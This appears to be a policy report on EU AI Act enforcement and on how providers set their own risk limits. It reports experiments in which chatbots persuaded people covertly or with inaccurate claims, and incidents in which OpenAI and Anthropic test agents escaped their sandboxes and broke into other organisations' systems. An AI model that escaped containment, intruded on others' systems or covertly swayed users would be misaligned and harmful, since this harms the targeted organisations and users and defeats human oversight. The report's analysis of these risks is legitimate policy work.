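More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1 and the share that were inaccurate from 16.0% to 29.7%. A user would therefore encounter roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

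The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A model that made only true claims might therefore be just as persuasive if it could make enough of them.

However, listeners are a weak check on inaccurate claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and run the models. They add that a fast and accurate model could leave citizens better informed than ordinary political advertising does.

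### From a paid survey to an election

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a model about a topic the researchers had chosen. The results could overestimate the danger, because during an election a voter can close the chat, ignore politics or hear the other side an hour later. But they could also underestimate it, because people may trust a chatbot they use every day and hear its arguments for months.

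Velez and colleagues tested this possibility with their own chatbot and registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. It had no instruction to do so in the other groups. At the end, people in one of these other groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

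| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because it seldom happened. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised the topic with only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, but by the end 40% had still not encountered the argument. Those who encountered it changed their views only slightly, presumably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion. People in this group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

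Time reduces the effect further. When researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rough formula combines these limits:

average shift = share of voters reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that remains

Suppose 5% of voters have a conversation that moves their support by 21 points, and 40% of the effect remains on election day a month later. Average support among all voters then shifts by 0.05 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.4 points, which could decide only a very close vote. If half of all voters had such a conversation, the shift would be 4.2 points. Reaching more people may therefore matter more than another small improvement in the model.

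The field experiment does not rule out larger effects. It covered one issue, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade. But few Americans have firm opinions on that issue, so views on abortion or a presidential candidate would probably move even less.

### Setting a measurable limit

The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for manipulation, based on what the model can do and including at least one tier the model has not reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the four specified ones. Manipulation is one of the four, so it must have tiers, even though they are probably harder to define for it than for the other three.

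A tier for persuasion is harder to define than one for weapons, because teachers, charities and doctors also want persuasive skill, while a weapons tier can describe help that almost no ordinary user needs. A provider could set its tier at moving opinion by 15 points in one conversation. That is measurable, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best combination of methods would already achieve 15.9 points. The threshold is also a poor indicator of harm, because a model that met it might barely affect an election if few people discussed politics with it. The provider would also have to decide whether to measure changes in opinions or in actions, since the two do not rise together.

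A more useful tier would combine capability with evidence about behaviour and exposure, which the Code permits. For example, a provider could measure how much the model changes people's opinions, how often it complies with requests to argue covertly for a candidate, and how many users discuss elections with it. The AI Office has encouraged signatories to use usage data like the last of these. At the Code's Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, it presented ways to assess systemic risk using information about real-world use, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

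According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 510,000 a day on these subjects.

Outsiders could check for hidden persuasion too, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. An auditor could ask a model the same thousand questions every week and look for a sudden political slant. This would be harder if the provider gave the model different instructions for different users, so the auditor would need accounts that look like those of ordinary voters.

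### Harms that signatories may rule out

The Code's longer list includes discrimination, economic security and the concentration of power. A related danger is that many services depend on a few models. All these harms grow with a model's reach, but some are more closely linked to advanced capabilities than others.

| Harm | Does it grow with capability? | Does it meet the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
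| Discrimination | Uncertain | Only if the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models |
| Concentration of power | Yes, if one company is far ahead | Possibly |
| Economic security | Partly | Only for losses that a weaker model could not prevent |
| Many services depending on one model | Usually not | Usually not |

**Discrimination.** Wide use of one model can make discrimination worse even if the model is no more biased than others. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each with a different screening model that has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting that person. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten rejections is about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model and it always treats the application the same way, the chance is 20%. This harm comes from how many employers use the model. Advanced capabilities would also matter if employers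 trusted only the best models to reject applicants without human review.

**Concentration of power.** Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways that persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns might get better models than their rivals, or the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. The second danger would remain even if every campaign had equal access. Persuasive AI could also spread power more widely, since a small charity could now afford a model that persuades as well as a professional.

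This risk suits the Act's moving standard unusually well because it is closely tied to being ahead of rivals. A company's power over its customers falls once they can choose an equally good model from someone else, whereas a model's help with a virus stays dangerous after rivals catch up. The risk is still difficult to attribute to a single model, because a company's power also depends on its money, data centres and existing customers.

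**Economic security.** Suppose 1,000 European firms each save €1 million a year with a frontier model and would save €800,000 with an older one. If the provider withdraws the frontier model and the firms switch immediately, they lose a total of €200 million a year because the older model is less capable. If switching takes three months because they prepared poorly, they lose another €200 million in savings that the older model could have provided during that time.

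**Dependence on a few models.** Before the EU adopted the Act, Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert warned in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's policy paper *Governing General Purpose AI* that a flaw in one model could spread to thousands of services. Suppose 1,000 services each fail on one day a year. If they use separate models, about three fail on an average day and customers can go elsewhere. If they share one model, all 1,000 may fail on the same day. The total number of failures is the same, but simultaneous failures could stop payments or hospital bookings across a country. The Act's definition usually excludes this risk, because a cheap, ordinary model could cause it.

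### The dispute over priorities

The debate over which AI risks deserve attention has become increasingly divisive, according to *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Critics of the focus on catastrophe point out that biased decisions and sexual deepfakes already harm people, while an AI-assisted epidemic has never happened. They fear that companies and regulators will spend their limited staff time on hypothetical dangers. Civil society groups made this argument when discrimination was removed from the Code's main list of risks during drafting.

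Defenders of the narrower list reply that waiting for proof of a catastrophe would be reckless, and that other laws deal better with present harms. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes one example, a separate part of the Act that has banned AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers the small models that can make such images, but it came only after Grok had produced them in large numbers.

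Other rules protect people less well against hidden persuasion. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, people must be told when they are dealing with certain AI systems, and anyone who publishes realistic AI-made images, audio or video must disclose that AI made them, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) explains. This helps against a fake video of a candidate, but not when someone knows that a chatbot is a machine and is unaware that its provider has told it to favour one side. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

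The EU's rules for online platforms also have gaps. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has not yet made clear how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users and society. It also warns that AI could worsen problems in the advertising market. Legislators may close some gaps. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports on plans for new rules against manipulative design. Until such rules apply, the existence of other laws is a weak reason to drop a harm from the Code.

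When the European Commission announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks as something providers of the most advanced models must address. This gives the AI Office some basis for questioning a provider that rules out discrimination without testing for it.

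## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify how much risk may remain. Under the Code of Practice, each provider sets its own limit, justifies it to the AI Office and releases a model only if the remaining risk is within that limit.

### The duties in Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists the four duties. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

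Samwald and colleagues turned "without undue delay" into deadlines for signatories of the Code to report incidents. Each deadline runs from the day a provider learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
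| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Providers have less time to report a cybersecurity breach than a death, presumably because an attack can reach new victims while officials wait for the report. They must also report harm that they think their model is reasonably likely to have caused, even if they aren't certain.

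### From a test result to a decision

A signatory first writes a Framework, a document that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. While it develops a model, it runs light tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as certain amounts of training compute. Before release, it has to complete a full assessment:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
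3. Compare the results with the acceptance criteria, including a safety margin.
4. Proceed if the risks are acceptable. If not, add safeguards and start again.

For the four specified risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers. Suppose a company wants to know how well its new coding model can attack computer networks. The company's Framework has a tier for models that can break into at least 50% of 200 simulated company networks without human help. The new model breaks into 84 of them, or 42%, so it does not reach that tier.

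That is below the tier, but the safety margin has to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. With only 200 networks, chance alone could shift the result by about 7 percentage points. In earlier tests, outside experts also got 5 points more out of the company's models than its own staff did, because they gave the models better tools. The company therefore adds both figures:

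42 + 7 + 5 = 54%

The company now has to treat the model as having reached the tier. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and does not specify its size. If the company had allowed just 5 points, the total would have been 47% and the model would have stayed below the tier.

When a model reaches a tier, the company must put in place the safeguards that its Framework lists for that tier, such as limiting the strongest hacking functions to vetted users, and then test whether attackers can get around them. The company does not have to abandon the model, but if testers can still get around the safeguards in an afternoon, it has to improve them or hold the model back. The Framework must also include a higher tier that the model has not reached, perhaps at 80%, and estimate when the company will reach it.

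The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which must include the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, the company might have to reconsider if somebody published an easy way around its filters. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has looked for qualified ones and found none, or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

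The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. The Office can challenge the company's reasoning afterwards, when people may already be using the model.

### Who should set the limit

The company in the example chose the 50% tier itself. If it had chosen 60%, the same model would have passed, even with the larger margin. It also chose the 200 networks, and a harder set would have lowered the score without making the model safer.

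Real companies' tiers differ too. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the tiers that three developers had set by 2025 for models that can do AI research.

| Developer | What a model must be able to do to reach the tier |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accelerate AI research, including improvements to its own capability |
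| Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely; at a higher tier, dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past; at a higher tier, replace any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

A model could do all of a junior researcher's work without speeding up progress much, for example if the company lacks the chips to run more experiments. That model would reach Anthropic's lower tier but perhaps not Google DeepMind's. A regulator who knew only that one company had reached a tier and another had not could easily conclude that the first company's model was more dangerous.

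There are good reasons to let providers set the tiers. They know their models best, and a number fixed in law could be out of date within months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's minimum standard far stricter than companies' earlier practice. A company that has to write down its limit in advance also finds it harder to relax it when a profitable model is ready for release.

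But providers also earn money from every release, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Safety engineers in other fields usually need someone else's consent before they can accept a risk. According to the University of York's *Risk acceptance*, a guide to the safety of robots and autonomous systems, any remaining risk must be accepted by the bodies that approve the system's operation. The British Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* requires the contractor, the project's safety manager and a safety panel to agree at least that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this British standard, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

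The Code has rules meant to reduce the conflict of interest within the company. The executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development, and the company must not retaliate against staff who raise concerns. These rules can make internal objections more likely, but the same management still decides whether to release the model.

As a reasonable compromise, the AI Office could publish minimum standards for the four specified risks and let companies set stricter ones. A company could still write its own tests, but it could no longer decide alone that helping a beginner break into half of all networks was acceptable. The AI Office would need enough experts to set these standards well. Before the office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

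### Where benefits count

Under the Code, a provider may release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. No provision lets the provider offset those risks against the model's benefits, and the Model Report has no place for such a calculation. A provider could not, for example, justify a dangerous biological capability by showing that the model also helped cancer researchers.

Benefits can still influence the result indirectly. The Code encourages safeguards that preserve beneficial capabilities, so a provider choosing between two equally effective filters should use the one that blocks fewer vaccine researchers. A provider may also consider benefits when it sets a tier, although it has to justify the tier in terms of risk.

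A model's benefit counts more directly if it reduces the same risk that the model increases. The Code lists the offence-defence balance among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider can consider how much its model helps defenders. Suppose a model would add €300 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks but also help companies repair flaws that would otherwise have cost €200 million a year. The provider could reasonably estimate the added risk at €100 million a year. It could not subtract a further €100 million for the value of better batteries that the model helped chemists develop.

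Leaving out other benefits prevents abuse. Nearly every frontier model is useful to millions of people, so a provider that could count all these benefits could justify almost any risk, especially if it made the estimates itself. The earlier example of open and vetted access also showed that whether the total is positive can depend on one uncertain probability, and that the total can hide who suffers the losses.

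But ignoring benefits also leads to strange results. Two models with the same risk get the same treatment even if one writes advertising slogans and the other finds new antibiotics. People consider benefits when they judge most technologies. They accept some road deaths because they need to travel, but would tolerate far fewer from a fairground ride. If society wants to accept more risk from a model that saves lives, elected legislators or a public authority should make that decision, using evidence from people other than the provider.

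### When a competitor releases a riskier model

Some companies set limits that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

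Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a similar clause, because the company would add little to the total risk if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest tier for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might not reach that tier if it only provided help that people could get elsewhere.

Strict safeguards on one model inconvenience honest users and do little good if attackers can use another. But a company that relaxes its safeguards for this reason gives the next company the same excuse, so small added risks can accumulate.

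The Code does not explicitly allow a provider to relax its acceptance criteria because of a competitor. Its security rules do, however, exempt a provider from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. The same reasoning is harder to apply to misuse. A competitor's commercial model can be withdrawn or improved, while a downloadable model stays available permanently, so only a downloadable model is a good reason to change a long-term limit.

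### The first enforcement case

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to check whether providers follow such procedures. Its first major test concerns the agents that broke into other organisations' systems during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report of 14 October cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies but said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

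The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel's 60 members only advise and do not decide on fines.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents attacked any organisations in the EU, because such attacks would strengthen its case that the risks exist "at Union level".

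A formal investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request documents or access to a model before it opens proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, on request, grant access to the file. It can also close the case without a fine and reopen it later if, for example, the company gave misleading information.

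The Commission may ask for a model's parameters, its source code and every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see which tests officials are running. In urgent cases, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach of the Act appears likely at first sight.

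The Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be a much larger share of its turnover.

Timing could complicate the case, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before that date. The Commission might then focus on what the company did afterwards, such as whether it corrected its risk assessments.

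### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The more fundamental dispute is whether the AI Act applies to these tests. It concerns two provisions, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a provider builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system has been "placed on the market or put into service".

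Article 2(6) probably does not help the companies much. A company that builds a general-purpose model to improve its products has more than one purpose, even if its researchers also learn something. Pistillo reads the exclusion narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which also separates scientific research from product development and limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than a tonne of a substance a year. An agent that escapes onto the internet is not under controlled conditions. But the comparison does not bind a court, and other lawyers prefer a comparison with data protection law, which defines research much more broadly.

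Article 2(8) is a greater obstacle for the Commission because it has no "sole purpose" requirement. Recital 25, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the exclusion also covers "product-oriented" research and testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes.

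Others disagree. Herbosch (2026), a legal scholar and member of the Commission's scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, though similar incidents in future might not be reportable. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they never release it.

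The best argument for this wider view concerns models that a company already uses internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo therefore argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when internal use begins rather than when the first customer gets access.

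But the same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could also argue that its staff used the model only in the United States. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act does not cover tests done before any internal use. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI was already using its research model for company work beyond testing, and that this use had a sufficient connection to the EU.

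Another argument is that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But "development" could also mean further development of a model already on the market, so it does not settle the question for a model with no customers.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents attacked real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic meant to run simulations, and the agents reached real systems by accident. A court could refuse to let a company benefit from a sandbox that failed to contain its agents, but it would have to read the definition more broadly than its wording.

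| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company tests a prototype that nobody uses for other work | Probably not, because of Article 2(8) |
| Staff in the EU use an unreleased model every day to build products | Arguably, on Pistillo's reading |
| A university builds a model only for a scientific study | No, because of Article 2(6) |
| A company tests a model that is already on the EU market | Yes |

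The last row matters for Anthropic, which sells Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in its incidents. If Mythos 5 was already on the market during a test, the company cannot rely on the exclusion for tests before release.

The Commission could also avoid most of the dispute by relying on the Code, which both companies signed. The Code requires a provider to update its Model Report if a serious incident involving a "similar model" undermines its reasons for considering a released model safe. If OpenAI's research model is exempt but shares much of its training with a model that European customers use, the Commission could ask what OpenAI did about the commercial model after learning how the research model behaved. It would not need to prove that the test itself was illegal. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case see a possible failure of risk assessment during internal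 research, a more ambitious theory.

If the companies' position is adopted, the most capable models could go unsupervised when providers know least about them, but adopting the Commission's position in full might force a researcher to carry out a full assessment before trying out a prototype. Legislators could avoid both outcomes by requiring companies to report every escape from a test environment, whether or not they plan to release the model, while exempting ordinary experiments. This would give the AI Office early warning with little burden on research.

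### Whether developers should slow down

The incidents have also led to calls to slow AI development. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its existing rules give regulators the tools they need. The Code contains a modest way to slow a company down, because a signatory must stop if it can foresee that its model will soon pose an unacceptable risk. For example, a company that expects to reach a dangerous tier in three months but needs six to prepare the safeguards has to wait. But the company makes both forecasts, and competitors that use different tiers can continue.

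In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate" and that even staff at AI companies felt powerless to control the pace. That powerlessness would explain why companies ask for rules they could in principle follow voluntarily, since each may want to slow down only if its rivals do the same.

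Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The objection is somewhat convincing for testing and inspections, which a company worth hundreds of billions can afford more easily than a new rival. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models.

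Delay also does harm. Suppose a future model leads to a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and the drug arrives 75 days later because the model does. About 2,000 people would die whom the drug would have saved. The delay would save as many lives, on average, if it made a disaster that kills a million people about 0.2 percentage points less likely. Nobody can measure the effect of a waiting period that precisely, so the arguments for and against delay both depend on judgement.

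Amodei's proposal would limit this drawback, because biologists could use the new model while its developer waited to use it for AI research. But if each wait added 75 days, a company that would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months would produce about 1.4 a year instead of two. The slowdown would be smaller if the company could do other necessary work, such as building data centres, during the wait.

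A delay that applied only in Europe would be much harder to defend. American and Chinese companies would continue to build stronger models, and criminals could use them against European hospitals while the hospitals waited to use the same models to repair their software. European companies would lose productivity, and the rest of the world would not slow down. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended in November 2026 that Europe reduce its strategic dependencies, which would be harder if only European developers had to wait.

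A waiting period would therefore work best if the main AI powers adopted it together and could check that the others complied. The EU can act alone where the benefit does not depend on other countries, for example by requiring better test environments from every company that sells models in Europe.
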